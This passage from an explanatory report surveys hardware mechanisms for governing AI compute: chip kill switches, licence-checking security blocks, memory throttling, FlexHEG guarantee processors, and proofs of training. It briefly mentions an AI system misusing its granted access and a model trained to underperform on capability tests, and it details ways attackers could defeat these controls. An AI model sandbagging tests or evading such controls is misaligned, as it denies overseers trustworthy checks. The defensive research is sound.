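An order to stop can still suit a data centre whose owner wants to shut down its own AI system, though a smuggler would have no reason to let such an order reach the chip. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, designed a module that watches data on its way to the chip's memory for a 64-byte trigger from an outside monitor, and disables or slows the chip when it receives a genuine one. Forzani added the module to the circuit descriptions of two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted correct triggers and rejected repeated ones. Forzani also tried hiding the trigger in ordinary sentences, but found that statistical analysis could detect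 the hidden triggers.

Every restart resets all the allowances to zero, so a data centre that loses power cannot compute again until it has sent out new numbers and received licences for them. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. Longer licences would help during a network outage, but not after a power cut.

The same rule means the design protects against theft much better than the firmware version does. A thief has to unplug a chip to move it, which erases its allowance, and no stored licence will match the numbers that the blocks generate afterwards. In the firmware design, a thief could use any fresh licence that came with the chip.

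### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact version with fewer than 9,000 gates, the basic units of digital logic. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, and he allows 40,000 for the block. The random number generator needs only about 70. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share that 10,000 blocks would take up is

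10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

The cryptographic part of Forzani's module takes up less than a millionth of a chip's area. This is of the same order as one of Petrie's blocks, which would use half a millionth of an H100's transistors.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block tight. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, he expects designers to need extra circuits that detect disturbances in the power supply and block side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The chip does have room for larger blocks. At 200,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5 percent of the chip, while 2,000 would fit in the original 0.5 percent. Side-channel attacks are also less of a concern for the main design, because a circuit that only checks signatures has no secret to leak.

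Deciding where to put the blocks may be harder than finding enough space for them. Signals have to cross each part of a chip within a fixed time, and an extra circuit can delay them. Petrie would put the blocks where signals have time to spare, but he concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the layout.

### What an attacker would have to do

Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders must stop every attack, because the attacker must get past every block without damaging the chip. Suppose a technician can disable a block safely 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks and still having a working chip is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. At a success rate of 99.99 percent, the chance rises to 37 percent, so the protection depends heavily on how risky it is to disable each block.

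Engineers edit finished chips with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild microscopic connections. According to Petrie, the most common of these tools are too coarse for the features on the newest chips. He would also place the transistors that check the licence right beside those that do the useful work, so that a slight editing error would damage both. With several copies of the allowance counter in each block, one edit would not be enough.

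Unlocking 10,000 chips this way would require 100 million edits. With 100 machines running continuously, that would take 114 years at an hour per edit, but less than two years at a minute per edit.

The main opponent in the paper's threat model is a secret non-government project with a budget of about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. It wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If it spent its whole budget on 10,000 chips, it would have $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block.

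A state that attacks openly is harder to defend against. Petrie notes that it may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography, own specialised equipment, and have helped design or make the chip. Ansari doubts that even a state could edit thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a back door added during design, fabrication or packaging, because it would be in every chip of a production run.

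Petrie's defence is to audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. If an attacker had altered one chip in 100, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. They would still have to notice the change among 80 billion transistors.

### Flaws that all the blocks share

Thousands of copies of a block offer little protection against a mistake in their shared design, so Rohlf's objection that a single flaw could unlock every chip still applies if the chips use only one type of block. Petrie recommends mixing several types, including some that use signature methods a quantum computer could not break, some that use secret keys, and some that use no cryptography.

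A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits, and the issuer would keep a copy. For each licence, the block would request 50 of those bits, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. Petrie calculates that forging a licence would then take about 2^25 guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second.

This calculation assumes that 25 of the 50 bits are unknown every time. If the block issued a new request after each wrong guess, some requests would happen to contain far fewer unknown bits. The attacker would know each bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise guess it correctly half the time, so the average chance of a correct answer would be (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At one guess per second, the attack would take about three weeks. Such a block would need a longer secret or a longer delay between guesses.

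Other attacks target all the blocks together. A sudden change in the power supply might make many of them skip the signature check at once. Petrie proposes varying the timing of the checks at random and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense interference. An attacker could also write a program that uses only the parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, auditors would have to confirm that every route for data and computation passes through several blocks.

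### No secret on the chip, but a valuable one outside it

In the main design, an attacker could dissect a block and read its public key, but would learn nothing that helps forge a licence. Forzani's module stores a secret key on the chip, so anyone who extracted it could create valid triggers. The secret-key blocks in Petrie's mixture would have a similar weakness, so he would give each block a different key to prevent an attacker who read one from unlocking the others.

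The public key would be part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it after manufacture, including the maker if a thief stole the matching private key. In the firmware design, lawful owners could at least install an update with a new key. Petrie would limit the damage from a theft by using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

Losing the private keys would be just as serious for owners. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

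### What stands in the way

Security blocks need new hardware. Petrie expects this hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for development and another four years for sufficiently wide deployment. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks, older chips would provide less than 4 percent of the total after four years.

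The blocks also require data to leave the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per licence request and recognises that this could worry operators of isolated data centres. At 16 bytes per random number, 10 kilobytes covers only about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes, so a data centre with 100,000 such chips and daily licences would send out 16 gigabytes a day. The firmware design requires no data to leave after the first list of chips.

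Encrypted data look like random numbers, so a guard who inspected these files could not tell whether they contained part of a stolen model. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit into about two months of requests. The operator could reduce the risk by fixing the size and number of the files. A thief inside the building would then have to replace some blocks' numbers with stolen data, and those blocks would receive no usable licences.

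Outsiders cannot add licence-checking blocks to a chip without the help of the leading chip designers, and Nvidia opposes the idea, arguing in a blog post that kill switches "create single points of failure". Embedded blocks only partly address this objection. The failure of one circuit would not unlock the chip, but the signing keys would remain an attractive target. Each block could also have a fault that stops lawful work. If one block in a million were defective, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one bad block. Petrie thinks designers can manage this risk with the methods they already use for other components.

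Petrie's paper reports no prototype, and Ansari gives hardware off-switches the same "requires R&D" rating as on-chip metering. Work on the blocks seems to have continued, since Ma and Forzani cite a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos called *Security Block Architecture*. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the advocacy group, claims that it has built prototypes of hardware-level controls for shutting down AI models. He gives no technical details, so it is unclear how closely the prototypes resemble Petrie's design. A chip that needs authorisation to run was still a proposal in September 2026, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

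### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani worry about a different danger, an AI system that misuses the access its owner has given it. They want to slow that system without stopping everything else on the chip. Besides the clock-speed reductions described above, they tested limits on the chip's internal memory. They preferred the memory limits because lower clock speeds affect all kinds of work.

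Three of the four limits the researchers chose act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share. The fourth acts on the smaller shared memory inside each core. They tested the limits in Accel-Sim, which simulates a graphics processor cycle by cycle, with settings modelled on an Nvidia A100. The simulated chip ran matrix multiplications of the sizes found in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers took measurements on a real A100 to help choose representative calculations, but they measured the slowdowns only in simulation.

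| Limit at its strictest setting | Performance lost while processing a prompt | Performance lost while generating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache reduced to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache sends data at one-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| One-eighth of the normal access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

The first two limits have opposite effects because the two stages use memory differently. When a model processes a prompt, it uses the same data many times, so a smaller cache forces the chip to fetch that data repeatedly from its slower main memory. When the model generates an answer, it reuses little data, and the chip has too little other work to do while it waits for data to arrive. The chip would need at least two of the limits to slow both stages.

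Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics work. The cache limits slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI calculations. The shared-memory limit also mainly affected the AI calculations, though it slowed one scientific program that relies heavily on that memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

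Each limit would need little extra circuitry, at most about 10,000 flip-flops, which store one bit each. The chip could change the setting in a single clock cycle. Performance during prompt processing then took at most about 80,000 cycles to settle at its new level, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

An 80 percent slowdown would be a weak penalty for an expired licence. RAND's scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its performance, according to Ansari. Ma and Forzani found that some combinations of limits had a larger effect than expected from their separate results. For example, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing that memory as well makes the delays much worse.

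The Princeton design also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access, whereas Petrie's design is meant to resist such tampering. The Princeton limits take effect only when triggered, and a smuggler could block the trigger. To use these limits for licensing, a designer would have to make the slow setting the default and let a valid licence turn it off. The designer would also need new tests on training, which involves large matrix multiplications and so might respond to the limits much as prompt processing did.

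## Counting computation and capping a training run

An expiring licence limits how long a chip can run, but laws about large models usually refer to the total number of operations used to train one model. The revoked American executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Ansari points out that both rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves. A compute cap would instead use the hardware's own count, and could stop the run when that count reached a limit.

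### What a meter can measure

According to Ansari, RAND's list covers six quantities that the H100 already tracks: floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink traffic, PCIe traffic and power. Clock cycles, which Petrie chose for his licences, are another option. A chip's owner can alter the readings from Nvidia's current monitoring software, but each measure would be incomplete even if he could not.

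| Quantity | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | The quantity that the laws refer to | Whether the work was training, use of a finished model, or waste |
| Instructions | The mix of work; many multiply-and-add steps suggest AI | The size of each instruction, since a single one can perform thousands of operations |
| Memory accesses | How much data the chip moved | How often the chip reused the data |
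| NVLink and PCIe traffic | Whether chips are working together | Work done between exchanges |
| Energy | Roughly how hard the chip worked | The kind of work, and how efficiently the chip did it |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip ran | Whether it was waiting for data |

Memory accesses show how large these gaps can be. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n^3 operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which moves at least 6n^2 bytes if the numbers are 16-bit. The chip therefore does at most about n/3 operations per byte, so it can do ten times as much computation per byte with 3,000-row matrices as with 300-row matrices.

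Energy measurements are harder to falsify because the owner would have to alter the hardware. But a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise false alarms.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) recommend combining several measurements, since an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. An owner who halved the reported number of operations, for example, would also have to explain why the chips had used so much power.

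An accurate count of computation still does not show what the computation was for. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80 percent of a data centre for running finished models and 20 percent for training, when all of it is being used to train one model. Software that classifies workloads might detect this. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a developer could add irrelevant computation to confuse such a classifier.

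### Why a limit on each chip does not limit the run

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, its daily total is

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

At that rate, 100,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Each chip has then done 10^21 FLOP, and a chip used for serving a model to customers for the month could have done just as much. The count on a single chip therefore does not show whether the chip was part of a large training run.

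No per-chip limit solves this. To keep a million chips from reaching 10^26 operations together, a regulator would have to stop each one at 10^20, after about three days of work. A limit of 10^22 would let each chip run for most of a year, but 100,000 chips could then perform 10^27 operations in total. The developer could also save the model when the chips reached their limits and continue on new ones. To cap a training run, the count has to follow the model from chip to chip.

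### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is the most detailed published design for such a count. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, describes a "compliance processor" that would inspect instructions before they reached the AI chip. It would also receive performance counts, signed data from other compliance processors, and the time from a protected clock.

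Petrie and Aarne call their version of this component the guarantee processor, and it shares a secure enclosure with one or more AI chips. They favour placing it at an "interlock", a point that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then observe the traffic without relying on the AI chip to report it accurately.

A separate processor can be small and simple enough for its makers to publish the design, while Nvidia would not publish the design of a whole AI chip. Foreign governments could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors to look for back doors. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when their outputs differ.

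The guarantee processor could check the AI chip's work by repeating a random sample of it. For this, Petrie and Aarne want it to have the computing power of one of the 192 cores on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5 percent of the chip's total. If the AI chip misreported one block of work in every 100, the chance that 500 random checks would all miss the false blocks would be 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent.

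Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best protection, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

They therefore suggest starting with the network card, which other companies can replace. Amazon already installs its own cards in some Nvidia systems. However, chips connected by NVLink exchange data directly, without going through the network card, so they would all have to be counted as one unit, and the enclosure would have to surround them all.

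### How chips form an encrypted cluster

A guarantee processor needs to know which chips its incoming data came from. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure before a job starts:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor lists the chips it will send data to.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a stored table.
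4. It generates a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follow.

A chip outside the cluster cannot read this traffic or insert data into it. If an outside authority approves the connections, it also learns the size of each cluster before the job begins, which could support the cluster limits discussed in a later section.

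Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. An H100 can move 900 billion bytes per second over NVLink and perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so encrypting and authenticating all of that traffic would use about 3 percent of its computing power. Dedicated circuits could do this instead, leaving that computing power for the AI work.

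To save effort, each chip uses the same session key for all its recipients. An attacker who broke into one guarantee processor could therefore impersonate every chip that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders also periodically sign a summary of their recent messages with a private key that the recipients do not have.

### Adding up the work without counting it twice

If each chip in a training run sent its running total of computation along with its results, and the recipient added that number to its own total, the same work would be counted many times, because the chips exchange results constantly. For example, if two chips each did one unit of work before every exchange, each chip's total would be 2,046 units after ten exchanges, although together they had done only 20.

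Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for every chip that contributed:

1. The operator switches each AI chip off for long enough to erase its memory, so that no earlier results remain.
2. When the chip restarts, the interlock gives it a new session number and a count of zero.
3. The interlock raises the count as the chip works. It could take the figures from performance counters, from the chip's instructions or from its power use.
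4. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches a log that lists every contributing session and its count.
5. The recipient's interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

The total for any piece of data is the sum of the entries in its log. Suppose chip A does 5 units of work and sends the result to chip B, which does 3 more and sends its result back. The log that comes back lists 5 for A and 3 for B. Chip A already has its own entry, so it adds only B's 3 and gets the correct total of 8. If the chips had sent only running totals, A would have added the 8 it received from B to its own 5 and reported 13.

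The logs are short because they leave out the details of the work. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. They estimate that a full record of a chip's operations would instead grow by about 10 kilobytes per second, or 1 gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

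The logs would use more of the network's capacity if the chips sent many small messages. Suppose a network card that can carry 100 gigabytes per second sends 1,000 messages per second, each with a full log. The logs would take up about 3 percent of its capacity in a cluster of 100,000 chips and 28 percent in a cluster of a million. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of whole groups to shorten the logs.

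A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long message, which would make the attached log out of date. To allow for this, the interlock can add a margin to the count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeds that margin.

The harder problem is data from outside the cluster. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, and load it into a new cluster as if it were ordinary training data. One of the two defences Petrie and Aarne propose is to have an auditor inspect the data, check that people produced it, and sign its hash. This may be difficult in practice because many training datasets now contain text written by AI models.

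The other defence is to delay outside data. The cluster accepts it only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash at least a set time earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting. A cluster could still accept small amounts of new data immediately if it kept a running total. If the rules allowed 1 gigabyte a day, a developer would need almost three years to bring in a 1-terabyte model this way.

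### What "tamper-proof" can mean

The log is reliable only if every device that writes it is secure. An attacker who controlled just one of the 100,000 guarantee processors could receive a partly trained model, delete its log and send it on as new work. A verifier might notice that a chip had sent out a huge model after doing very little work, but the attacker could invent a more plausible count. The count therefore has the same weakness as the fixed set.

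How much this matters depends on how well the enclosure protects the processor. O'Gara and colleagues call any measure that makes physical tampering harder "anti-tamper", and they define four more specific terms:

| Term | Meaning | Designs that aim for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has interfered | The enclosure in Petrie and Aarne's development plan; an intermediate stage of the CNAS rollout |
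| Tamper-respondent | The device reacts to interference, for example by deleting its keys | FlexHEG devices that enforce limits |
| Tamper-resistant | An attack costs more than some of the relevant attackers can afford | Petrie's embedded security blocks |
| Tamper-proof | No relevant attacker has the ability and budget to succeed | The full FlexHEG design; the last stage of the CNAS rollout |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for an enclosure that can withstand attacks by states, but warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, though nobody knows what this would cost per device. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for reporting past work if inspectors can visit. To enforce a cap against an owner who no longer cares about being caught, the device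 would have to disable itself before the owner reached the guarantee processor.

A tamper-respondent enclosure could have a fine mesh of wires in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh would change its electrical properties, and a battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. If the sensors detected tampering, the device could send a voltage surge through the AI chip or ignite a thin layer of reactive material on its surface. The overview report proposes keeping this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

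Another option, which needs no battery, is for the device to derive a secret key from the exact electrical properties of the enclosure and use it to decrypt firmware that the chip cannot run without. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, which destroys the key. However, Petrie and Aarne note that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak the decrypted firmware, which an attacker could then use on every chip.

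IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices in enclosures of this general kind. An AI chip is harder to enclose because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and needs a constant flow of air or liquid.

AI chips also break down often. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and that hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. An enclosure that nobody may open would make repairs much harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting many chips in one enclosure, including some spares, but an attacker who opened it would gain access to all of them.

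### Target date, funding and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them long afterwards. But they estimated that deployment would take two to four years, even if the parts were easy to add to existing systems. Counting from their April 2025 report, that means 2027 to 2029, so only the shortest estimate would meet the target.

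ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned their report and the overview. Petrie and Aarne also outlined a development project with a proposed budget of $10 million to $100 million. It would produce a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor, a way to record a chip's operations accurately, and software to check those records. Their estimates for the four parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them.

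One reported prototype measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail, but that is only one of the inputs a guarantee processor would need. In April 2026, Ansari rated FlexHEG as "requires R&D" and cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms still had no working prototypes. He also noted that nobody had published a measurement of how much a guarantee processor would slow an AI chip by handling all its traffic. No complete FlexHEG device seems to have become public by late 2026.

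### When the same number buys a better model

A cap on operations no longer limits what a model can do if developers can reach the same level of ability with substantially fewer operations. Ansari cites the argument that efficient open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have already made the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations "structurally obsolete".

Two models from 2024 took very different amounts of computation to train. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. The H800 is an H100 with slower links, so at 40 percent of the H100's peak speed the run would have used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold. By the same calculation, 54 days of Meta's run used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

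A regulator has to decide what a computation threshold is for before deciding whether to raise or lower it. A cap meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to fall as fast as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for that ability. If they reduced it to a third each year (a rate assumed for illustration), a developer could achieve with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP what had taken 10^26 two years earlier. A threshold meant to cover only the largest models would have to rise, because the computation used for those models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months.

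Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it, a short period of further training that typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in a month. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one that it never releases. A threshold that applied to each training run separately would miss both methods. FlexHEG's logs would include the earlier work if the logs stayed with the original model and its output.

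In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts can take a great deal of computation, but it looks like ordinary use of a finished model, so a meter that counted only training would miss it. FlexHEG would count a chip's work once the chip sent a successful attempt to the rest of the cluster, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may not count work on attempts that chips never send.

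A cap on training runs is even less effective at limiting computation after training. A developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question. A server with eight H100s performs about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so it would take about 1,000 years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The cap would not affect the server, however much the extra computation improved the answers.

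Supporters of FlexHEG reply that regulators could update the rules. A guarantee processor would accept new rules only with enough signatures from an agreed group. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small change to a number, such as the cap, could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. The processor would also need regular licences, and each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules the processor could still use. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay a lower cap by at most three months.

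Updates cannot undo training that has already happened, and a falling cap would affect more and more people. At the rate assumed above, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall after four years to 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s can perform in 36 days. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to stop dangerous small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

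Owners may also want a guarantee that regulators will not keep tightening the rules, which the basic set of always-permitted uses mentioned earlier would provide. But Petrie and Aarne point out that regulators could not lower the cap below this permanent minimum, even if small training runs became dangerous. If the software that guaranteed the minimum had a security flaw, the maker could not force owners to install a fix.

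Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually have to test what models can do as well as count operations. The overview report suggests a way to combine the two. Once a run passed a certain size, the guarantee processor could require regular tests and stop the run only if the model exceeded a set level of ability. The report acknowledges that a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, and that preventing this is an unsolved problem.

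## Proving what was computed without revealing it

A regulator can use attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and started with approved firmware, but not to find out how much computation went into a model, which data the developer used, or whether the model passed its safety tests. The developer could answer these questions by handing over its code, data and model, but few companies would trust a regulator, let alone a foreign one, with their most valuable secrets.

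Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare AI developers to people who sold used cars before the odometer. An honest seller could not prove that a car had low mileage, so buyers were reluctant to pay for one. To give developers such proof, they propose the FlexHEG design described in the previous section. Other researchers have tried to get similar evidence from the protected areas of existing chips, from repeating the training run, or from mathematics alone.

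### From a commitment to a signed certificate

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, use the term "workload certificate" for a chip's signed statement about a job. Suppose a developer wants to show that it trained a model on an approved dataset with fewer than 10^26 operations. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The developer sends the regulator hashes of its training code and dataset. This commits the developer to both, because any later change would produce a different hash.
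2. The two sides agree on a measuring program and inspect its code.
3. A protected area starts that program, and the chip attests to it. The developer then loads its code and data in encrypted form.
4. The program checks the code and data against the hashes, runs the training and counts the operations.
5. It hashes the finished model and tests it. The regulator can supply the tests in encrypted form, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them.
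6. The chip signs a short statement with the three hashes, the number of operations and the test results.

The regulator learns only what is in that statement. If the developer later released a different model under the same name, its hash would not match.

Some of these parts already exist. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source program that produces a limited certificate, and a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Google serves models from protected areas on its own TPUs, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A large training run would be much harder to certify. Nvidia's confidential mode switches off the performance counters that step 4 needs. It also allows at most eight chips per protected virtual machine, so a run on 100,000 chips would produce 12,500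 partial certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest linking these by having each chip check the certificates of the others in its cluster, or by having a main processor record which chips took part.

A matching hash shows that the developer ran the promised code, but not that the code really trained the model. For example, the code could overwrite the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with finished ones hidden in the "training data". Every entry in the certificate would be true, although the real training had happened elsewhere. Baker and colleagues would therefore accept only code in which every update has the form

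W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, ..., g_i).

Here W_i is the weights before step i. Each g is a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and u is a short rule for turning gradients into an update. The measuring program can recompute the gradients with its own code. A cheating developer would then have to hide the finished model in the code that calculates the error, where the regulator can concentrate its checks.

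Even a short statement reveals some information. The number of operations helps competitors estimate the developer's budget. Anyone who guesses which dataset the developer used can confirm the guess by hashing the same files, unless the developer mixed a secret random number into the hash. Each pass or fail result reveals up to one bit about the model, so a regulator with unlimited tests could gradually learn a great deal. The measuring program can limit the number and kind of tests, but it cannot hide the job's duration or power consumption from the data centre's operator.

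### Replaying parts of the training run

A regulator that distrusts the developer's chips could repeat some of the work on its own chips. It could use as evidence the snapshots of a model that developers regularly save during training so that they can resume after a fault. Baker and colleagues trace this use of snapshots to a 2021 paper on "proof-of-learning" and a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. In Shavit's proposal, chips would also securely log values that the repeated work should reproduce.

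The developer brings its snapshots, code and data to a separate cluster. The regulator supplies and guards the chips there, and the developer controls what information leaves the building. An inspector picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result is close to the later snapshot.

If the developer falsified a fraction f of these segments, the chance that m replays miss all of them is (1 − f)^m. With 5 percent of the segments false, 60 replays would miss them all less than 5 percent of the time. For a run with 10,000 snapshots, 60 segments are 0.6 percent of the training. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 29 days, replaying that share would take a 1,000-chip cluster about 17 days. Storing 10,000 snapshots of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would also require 20,000 terabytes, plus space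 for the extra data needed to resume training.

Random sampling is weak against a developer who splices two runs together. Only the segment at the join is false, and replaying 60 of 10,000 segments would find it 0.6 percent of the time. The regulator would need low-compute tests it could run on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights or for memorization of the most recent training data. It could also require random starting weights and a random order of training data, which would make a fake run harder to plan. But the order can't be fixed in advance in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data during training.

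Honest replays may not match exactly, because small differences in hardware behaviour change the results. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. They also caution that the defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks may appear.

### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The regulator would not have to trust the chip or its maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the developer first commits to its data and rewrites the calculation as equations, then proves that it knows values that satisfy them all.

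Much of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and every number in the result is a sum. The sumcheck method can verify a claim about a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round, the developer sends a short polynomial that summarises the remaining terms, and the regulator replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms left. A developer who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the chance that the regulator picks a number where the false polynomial matches the true one is at most d/p, where p is the number of values the regulator can choose from. With d = 2 and p = 2^256, the chance of cheating successfully over all 20 rounds is below one in 10^75.

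Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. AI chips are fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The developer must also account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and that the work fitted on a single chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

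The proofs of training closest to practical use cover a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proved single steps of this fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, the proofs took about 1,000 times as long as the steps themselves. At that ratio, a proof of the 29-day run would occupy the same 100,000 chips for about 80 years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that needs 16.8 seconds per step in its less demanding setting, or about two days for 10,000 steps. The system combines the proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

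The computation needed to prove that a finished model produced a given answer has fallen more quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days to prove (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes). That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas several newer systems prove the whole answer at once. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than that of the system behind the estimate. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable does not yet hide the model's weights. The most efficient system known to Song (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026) does hide them, but proving a calculation with it takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same prompt on an ordinary server.

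*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by proving only how well the finished model does on a test, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The work required does not depend on how long the training lasted. However, the proof contains no evidence about the training data or the number of operations, so it could support a rule about a model's abilities but not a compute cap.

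*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a calculation into parts, commits to the boundaries between them and proves a small sample. This made a proof possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it covered only two fixed parts and three chosen at random. If a single part other than the fixed two had been false, the chance of catching it would have been about 2 percent.

| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
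|---|---|---|---|
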